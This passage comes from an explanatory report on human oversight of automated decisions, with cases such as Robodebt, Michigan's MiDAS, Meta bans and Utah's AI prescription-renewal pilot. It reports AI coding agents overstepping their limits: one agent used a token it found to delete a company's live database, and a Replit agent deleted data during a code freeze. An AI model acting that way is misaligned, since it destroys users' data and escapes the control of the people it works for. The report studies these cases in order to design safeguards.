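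The scheme also made people prove that they didn't owe the money. Previously, staff had investigated discrepancies by reading the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system.

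Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week. By December there were many news reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from a debt collector. The government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally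 misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four others. Legal review could have stopped the scheme, but only if the people making the decision had seen the advice.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new payments will average roughly A$3,800.

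An auditor could have exposed the fault during the pilots by comparing a few dozen debts with people's payslips. If even one debt in ten was wrong, a random sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one wrong debt. But an auditor who only recalculated the averages would have found nothing wrong.

### MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS, which accused unemployment claimants of fraud, ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS also decided old cases, some dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. The state's penalty for fraud was 400%, according to a lawyer quoted in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017), so a claimant could owe a $4,000 penalty on top of repaying a disputed $1,000.

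The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The final review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
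|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had therefore often detected a real overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud. An investigator could have asked the claimant what happened before making an accusation.

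The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that in December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing service, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It reviewed the information he had submitted and withdrew the accusation in September, almost ten months after making it.

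The court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. In January 2024 a lower court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and describes claimants who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, harm that refunds couldn't undo.

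### Staff who applied the same rule

A defender of full automation could argue that adding a reviewer would have made little difference, because people worked in or around both systems and didn't stop them. Michigan's figures partly support this. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), issued midway through its review of the cases in which staff had taken part, gave the reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and treated the result as proof that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, which was much the same mistake as Robodebt's. Until the US Department of Labor disallowed this use of averaging, an investigator who followed the practice correctly would have approved a wrong accusation.

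Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. A phone call before the decision might have prevented those errors, so ordinary case review could perhaps have caught them without anyone questioning the rule.

Australia also ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015. Staff handled the cases, but when a welfare recipient didn't respond, staff still used the employer's figures to raise a debt. Requiring an official to approve each debt under that rule would mostly have slowed the scheme.

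The department's older reviews would have caught many of these errors, because staff had to find out what the person had earned before they raised a debt. That requirement was the important difference, rather than whether a human was involved. At the old rate, reviewing the scheme's first 866,857 discrepancies would have taken about 43 years. But the department had always chosen the largest and most suspicious discrepancies to review, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably already yielded most of the money.

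A caseworker who hears the same complaint every day might notice a fault in the rule that a reviewer may not see from one file. Caetano and colleagues point out that replacing frontline staff removes the common sense and discretion that organisations routinely rely on to control their decisions. Staff also need someone to report such faults to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes and giving them better ways to report problems.

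### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Gizmochina reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched the code, found an access token in a separate file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

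TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the backups were lost with the database and that the outage lasted 30 hours. These reports rely largely on Crane's account, in which he blamed the agent and Railway.

Few supervisors could notice, understand and stop a deletion in nine seconds, and an audit of past work might never have included anything like it. Requiring approval for deletions could have worked, as long as Crane didn't grant it out of habit. Technical limits would have been more reliable. The damage would have been much smaller if the token hadn't allowed the agent to delete live data, or if the company had kept a recent backup somewhere the token couldn't reach.

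Telling an agent not to do something is a weaker safeguard than removing its ability to do it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's ability to change the database.

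Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from the PocketOS agent's later confession. Such confessions are weak evidence of what caused a failure, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Logs of what the agent read and which commands it ran are more useful.

### Instagram bans and appeals that went nowhere

In 2025 more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several whom Meta had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. One, a 21-year-old woman in Texas, never learned which post led to the ban. She wondered whether it was a picture of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. She appealed, but Meta took more than two weeks to restore her account, and did so about seven hours after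 the BBC raised her case with its press office.

It is unclear how many of these decisions were fully automated. Meta says it uses both people and technology to enforce its rules, but did not comment on users' claims that AI also handles appeals. The company acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Human review did not always help. The BBC understands that a moderator reviewed and upheld the ban of a former teacher in London. Meta apologised the following month and restored his account.

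The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, received more than 750 comments when it considered account bans. Many came from users who said they couldn't appeal, or that the appeal also seemed to be automated. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the board upheld a ban on an account that had threatened a journalist, but Meta had acted on the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. Like the banned users who contacted the BBC, she had to go around the official process.

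An appeal works as a safeguard only if it reaches someone who can change the decision, and soon enough. A Calgary DJ told CTV News that he had received no reply about 130 days after filing an appeal that was supposed to take one or two days. The person appealing also needs to know what they supposedly did. The board wants platforms to give detailed reasons, disclose the role of automation, let users explain themselves in writing, and prioritise human review of borderline cases. Suspending debt collection until someone has decided the appeal would also help. Bauserman lost his tax refund while his protest was unresolved.

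Even a successful appeal may correct only one case. Australian tribunal members repeatedly set aside Robodebt debts because averaging a person's income couldn't by itself prove that they owed anything. The department recalculated those debts using other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could ignore the rulings more easily because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the important decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

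A lack of appeals also doesn't show that an organisation's decisions are right. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud findings, about 7% of the total. Nobody appealed the other 62,784, yet the agency later reversed about 70% of them. Some claimants may not have received or understood the accusation, or may not have been able to afford a lawyer.

### Measures that counted errors as successes

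The Australian government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme would have seemed to be making progress if judged by the amount of debt it raised, because every wrong debt added to the total. The department could instead have tracked how often payslips contradicted a debt and how many people never responded.

Meta's published figures have a similar weakness. In July 2025 it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children, but that figure does not show how many of the removals were mistaken. If 1% were, Meta would have wrongly removed 6,350 accounts. It could estimate the true share by auditing a random sample of its bans.

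### Which check catches which fault

Reviewing individual cases is most useful when the fault is visible in a single case. To find a fault in the rule, someone has to examine the rule or compare many results with independent evidence.

| Fault | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing from the case | Michigan claimants who had useful information but whom nobody had contacted | A reviewer who contacts the person before deciding |
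| One action does irreversible damage | The PocketOS deletion | Approval for that type of action, or a technical limit |
| The rule gives wrong results for many people | Averaging irregular wages | An audit against independent records, such as payslips |
| The rule is unlawful | Robodebt's use of averages as proof of debt | Legal review before launch, with the advice shown to whoever approves the system |
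| The organisation wrongly rejects a person's explanation | The London teacher's ban | An appeal to someone independent who can reverse the decision |

An audit can't replace legal review, because an accurate rule can still be unlawful. Even if averaging had matched most people's real earnings, the Australian government would have lacked the authority to treat an average as proof of a debt. A lawful rule can also produce bad results that no lawyer would notice.

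Whether the evidence is independent matters as much as the type of check. Suppose the prescription clinic's system follows an outdated guideline on doses for kidney patients. A pharmacist who uses the same guideline will approve the wrong doses, and an auditor who relies on it will count them as correct. The clinic would need evidence from outside the process to find the mistake, such as patients' blood tests or advice from a specialist who knows the guideline has changed.

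## Choosing an arrangement and writing the specification

An organisation has to choose an arrangement for each type of output, because the same system can make harmless mistakes and fatal ones. The prescription clinic's software renews both hay fever sprays and blood thinners, which don't need the same checks.

### Six questions, in order

The first question can override all the others, so it's worth answering before anyone pays for measurements.

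1. Does the law, or the nature of the decision, require a person? If so, no level of accuracy removes that person. But many laws require only that somebody hears an appeal, which is much less work than approving every case.
2. Is there time to intervene? If supervisors can't notice, understand, decide and act before the harm happens, supervision is no use. The choice is then between approval beforehand and no individual check.
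3. Is an output cheaper to check than to make? Running a program's tests costs little, so every output can get a check. If checking means redoing the work, people should see only a selection.
4. Does a reviewer reduce errors, given her measured catch rate and false override rate? If she helps only with some cases, and the system can pick those out, it should refer them to her.
5. Can the organisation afford to prove that the output meets its fidelity standard? If it can't, it has no good grounds for letting the system run unchecked.
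6. Can anyone undo the harm? If not, something has to stop a bad output before it takes effect, even if the other answers favour automation.

| Answers | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| The law requires a person's decision; or the harm is permanent, the output can wait, and a reviewer catches enough of the serious errors | Approval |
| People can stop the harm in time or undo it afterwards | Supervision |
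| A reviewer beats the system on some cases, and the system can tell which | Case-by-case referral |
| The law allows it, review costs more than it saves, the system has met its standard, and its worst errors are reversible or blocked | Full automation |
| Serious errors are permanent, reviewers can't catch them, and nobody can show that they are rare enough | Don't use the system for this |

### When two answers conflict

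The law may require a human reviewer even when she makes the results worse. The organisation then has to keep her, but it can change what she does. For example, she could phone the person affected before deciding, to learn facts that the system lacks. The organisation shouldn't count her as a safeguard against errors until it has measured an improvement.

A person should be involved when a system's actions could cause permanent harm, but sometimes no person is fast enough. Emergency braking, for example, can't wait for approval, and a supervisor would usually react too late. The remaining safeguards are testing and narrow limits on when the system may act. If those aren't good enough, the system shouldn't be built, as Bainbridge advised for industrial plants.

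Errors that are both rare and severe are the hardest to handle, because reviewing every decision can cost more than it saves, and proving that the errors are rare enough takes a very large audit. Suppose one decision in 10,000 would put a patient in hospital, at a cost of $100,000. A pharmacist who catches 60% of these errors saves an average of $6 per decision, but her review costs $10, and the clinic can't afford an audit large enough to prove that the error rate is that low. The clinic would do better to restrict what the system can do, for example by blocking certain drug combinations or limiting each renewal to 30 days.

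### Utah's staged release

The fourth and fifth questions depend on measurements that nobody has before the system runs. In a staged release, people check everything while they collect these measurements, then loosen the checks if the results are good.

In January 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, to take part in renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. It was the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state temporarily waived the rules that reserve renewals for licensed professionals.

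The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national dispensing record and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), set out three phases. The right-hand column applies the causal test to the renewals the system recommends.

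| Phase | Patients | Physician's review | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Human in the loop |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Human on the loop |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Full automation with an audit sample |

The list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is not strict, since the memorandum also proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, both on the list, have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache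 pills, from the list.

The contract listed the benchmarks for moving between phases, such as how often physicians agreed with the system, but set no thresholds for them. Utah was stricter with a later pilot, in which Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement in Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000.

The state has also changed the requirements for Doctronic to leave phase one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that phase one used to require 250 prescriptions in total and now requires 250 for each group of medications. The office must still approve the move.

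### Why physicians agreed 91% of the time, or 97%

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reports say that physicians agreed with either 91% or 97% of the recommended renewals, and both figures come from a data sheet that the state published in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals and wanted more information on the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9% and usually thought the renewal had been fine, so at least one of the two agreed with the system in 97% of cases.

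The 91% is the better estimate of how often an ordinary reviewer would agree with the system. The second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had accepted. If a second physician had objected to 5% of those, both physicians would have agreed with the system in only about 86% of cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other. That is reassuring about the system, but it also means that physicians' agreement is a rough measure of whether a renewal is right.

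Neither figure would have met Legion's 98%. But a request for more information doesn't prove that the renewal was wrong, and the state rated the risk in the disagreements as generally mild.

Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and the other 31% overcautious, or about nine needless escalations per 100 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be reasonable, but it would change the system after physicians had measured its agreement rate.

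The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

### The request to suspend the pilot

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected to learning about the pilot only after it had started.

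The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good answer about phase one, but the board was mostly worried about what would come after it.

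The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone can't show that a system is safe to run unsupervised. It wanted independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works worse for some groups of patients. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, so even a perfectly accurate renewal could mean the patient misses a useful visit (Stanford Law School, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

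The state replies mainly that critics compare the system with an ideal. In its memorandum, it points out that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, that Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills from dispensing records, and that about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. An imperfect renewal may well be safer for someone who would otherwise run out of pills. But the state also concedes that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic's system handles.

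The office recommended asking patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but letting them decline both. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause that denied liability for malpractice from its terms of service, and to exempt renewals from a damages cap that could be as low as $200.

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in phase three most will go out without anyone reading them. Although the contract protects the named physician from state discipline for relying on the system, patients can still sue. The physician could therefore become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for the errors of a system they had little control over. The state requires the company to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure itself, which should rightly put much of the cost on the company.

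About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group. The contract ran to October 2026, and the office would decide separately on any continuation.

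### What 250 cases can show

If a fault affected 2% of renewals, there would be a more than 99% chance of it appearing at least once in 250 cases, so phase one is a good test for common faults, provided the physicians recognise them. If they find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, with 95% confidence.

A dangerous error that affects one renewal in 1,000 would probably not appear in the first 250 cases. The chance of seeing it at least once is 22%, rising to 71% when the 1,000 cases of phase two are added. The original rule was weaker still, because 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Counting 250 for each group of medications is an improvement, but a rarely used drug could still pass because of good results for the common drugs in its group.

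A numerical pass mark helps less than it seems to, because a system can pass by luck. Legion's system passes its first test if physicians disagree with it in at most four of 250 cases (1.6%). A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has a 13% chance of passing.

More cases wouldn't solve every problem. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new drug and it wasn't in the dispensing record, the physician and the system would make the same mistake. Harm from a drug that slowly damages the kidneys may also take months to appear. The state would need to follow up with patients and compare their later blood tests and hospital visits with those of similar patients who saw a doctor.

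So 250 cases are a reasonable basis for moving to phase two, at least for drugs that do no serious harm within a few days, because a physician still reads every renewal in that phase. They are a poor basis for phase three. The plan to review 5–10% of renewals after that is also flawed, because precision depends on the number of renewals checked rather than the percentage. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, finding no errors in a 5% sample of 50 would only rule out error rates above about 6%.

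### The clinic's choices

The invented clinic can now fill in its own specification. It is considering a new system that it hopes will make about 100 minor errors and 5 that could make someone ill in 10,000 decisions. Suppose the law requires only that patients can take a refusal to a person. The clinic sorts its monthly requests into three groups:

- A pharmacist approves all 500 requests for high-risk drugs, because a mistake could do permanent harm within a day.
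- The system refers about 500 others, whose estimated chance of error is above 3%, the deferral threshold for a $10 review and a $500 error.
- The other 9,000 go out with no individual check.

In all three groups, separate software blocks any drug on the patient's allergy list. The clinic also asks patients to request renewals a week before their medication runs out, so a request can wait for the pharmacist without anyone missing a dose.

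### The role specification

| Field | What the clinic writes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct wrong decisions; second, hear patients who dispute a refusal | A wrong dose can't wait, but most disputes can wait a day |
| Trigger | High-risk drugs, referred cases and patients' requests | These are the cases where a person is most likely to help |
| Information | The full record, recent blood tests and, for high-risk drugs, the system's answer only after she has recorded her own | She needs evidence that doesn't come from the system |
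| Time | 6 minutes for a high-risk request, 3 for a referral, 10 for a dispute | High-risk requests need a look at blood tests, and disputes need a phone call |
| Authority | Approve, change or hold any request, and suspend the system for any drug; she phones the doctor before refusing a high-risk drug | Suddenly stopping a blood thinner can be as dangerous as wrongly renewing it |
| Training | The system's known faults, updated after each audit | Deciding about 24 high-risk requests a day before seeing the system's answer already gives her practice |
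| Workload limit | 6 hours of cases a day, then a second pharmacist takes over | An average day takes about four and a half hours, which leaves room for busy ones |
| Success measure | Catch at least 60% of 150 planted errors over three months | See below |

The 60% comes from the reviewer condition. Suppose four of the five errors that could make someone ill fall among the 500 high-risk requests, a rate of 0.8%, and each costs $5,000. A six-minute review costs $20, and the pharmacist also needlessly holds 1% of correct prescriptions, at $50 each. Her review then pays for itself if she catches more than 51% of the errors. If she catches 90 of 150 planted errors, her measured rate is 60% and her true rate is very likely above 53%. If she catches fewer, the clinic should redesign her job and, until then, have a second pharmacist also decide the high-risk requests.

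### The fidelity standard

This standard covers the 9,000 decisions that nobody checks individually.

| Field | What the clinic writes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of output | One decision about one drug for one patient | A patient may request several drugs, and one of them may be wrong |
| Reference answer | A pharmacist's decision, made without seeing the system's; a second pharmacist examines every alleged error | The second look removes false alarms |
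| Measure | The share of decisions with an error, by severity | One average would hide the dangerous errors |
| Threshold | Minor errors below 2%; errors that could make someone ill below 0.2%; all errors below 3% for patients with kidney disease | Explained below |
| Confidence | 95% for each threshold | A one-in-twenty chance of passing a system that is exactly at a limit |
| Operating conditions | Adults, the drugs and software version tested, and a visit to a doctor in the past year | The test says nothing about anyone else, and the yearly visit keeps the check-up that Mello worries about |
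| Permitted share of referrals | At most 10% of all requests | 1,000 referrals would take 50 hours, twice the expected time |
| Withdrawal trigger | Any of the events listed under "less freedom" below | The clinic should agree on these before it has a reason to argue about them |

The clinic's staff get 3% of requests wrong, so the 2% limit requires the system to make fewer errors than they do, even if all its errors are minor. The limit for kidney patients is the staff's overall rate. The 0.2% limit is set at the point where the expected harm equals the cost of a review. At $5,000 an error, both are $10 per decision. Below that rate, a pharmacist's review wouldn't be worth paying for on those errors alone, even if it caught every one.

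The specification sets no statistical threshold for errors that could put someone in hospital, so the blocking software and the pharmacist's approval of high-risk drugs have to prevent them.

### The audit plan

The clinic first runs the new system in the background while staff make the real decisions. The earlier plan of 3,150 test decisions assumed that the auditor notices every error. If she catches 80% of planted errors, she must check about 3,940 decisions, which takes 197 hours. The system passes if she finds at most 49 minor errors, 2 errors that could make someone ill, and 4 errors of any kind among the 390 or so patients with kidney disease. These are the highest counts that keep the upper bounds below the three limits.

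A system as good as the clinic hopes for has only about a 60% chance of passing all three tests. A larger sample would improve those odds, but the clinic has to choose the size before testing starts.

After launch, the clinic keeps its monthly audit of 600 decisions but draws the random half only from the 9,000 unchecked decisions. It draws the high-risk half from requests that the first pharmacist has already approved, so that half tests the system and the pharmacist together.

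The monthly work comes to about 127 hours: 50 for high-risk approvals, 25 for referrals, 17 for an assumed 100 disputes, 5 for planted errors and 30 for audits. Reviewing every request would take 500 hours.

### When to give the system more or less freedom

The pharmacist on duty can restrict the system immediately, without anyone else's approval. Loosening a restriction requires the audit figures and the agreement of someone outside the prescribing team, because loosening one too early could harm patients, while keeping an unnecessary one wastes staff time.

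The system gets less freedom in these cases:

- **Seven or more errors in the month's random 300.** The drugs involved go back to approval while the clinic investigates. As in the earlier plan, this happens by chance in about 3% of months.
- **Two errors that could make someone ill in the same 300.** All 9,000 decisions go back to approval. If the system is as good as the clinic hopes, the chance of this is about 1% a month. But a system right at its 0.2% limit would set it off only one month in eight, so the clinic also has to follow up complaints and calls from pharmacies.
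- **One error that could put someone in hospital, however it comes to light.** The system stops handling that drug the same day, because a safeguard that should have prevented the error has failed.
- **More than 1,000 referrals in a month.** Requests have probably changed in some way that the test didn't cover. The extra cases wait for a pharmacist, and the clinic doesn't raise the 3% threshold to clear the queue.
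- **A new software version or medical guideline.** The clinic reruns 10,000 past requests, checks every decision that changed, and updates the reference answers if the guideline is new.

It gets more freedom in two:

- **A new low-risk drug** can join the unchecked group after 1,500 decisions without an error that could make someone ill, which supports a rate below 0.2%. A pharmacist approves the first 300 beforehand, enough to rule out a rate above 1%, and reads the other 1,200 the next morning.
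- **A high-risk drug** can leave the approval list after 3,000 decisions in which the system made no serious error. That supports a rate below 0.1%, or $5 of expected harm against a $20 review. A drug with 50 requests a month would take five years to qualify, so most high-risk drugs will stay on the list.

The random audit stays at 300 a month however well the system performs. Halving it would cut the chance of noticing a tripled error rate from 79% to about 47%, at a similar false-alarm rate.

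The $5,000 value of avoiding an illness is the least certain number in the specification, because no audit can measure it. If the clinic's patients valued it at $50,000, the same reasoning would give a limit of 0.02%, and even a system that made no errors would need 15,000 checks to pass. Those checks would take a pharmacist 750 hours for each new version, and the clinic would probably have to keep approving many more of its drugs by hand.
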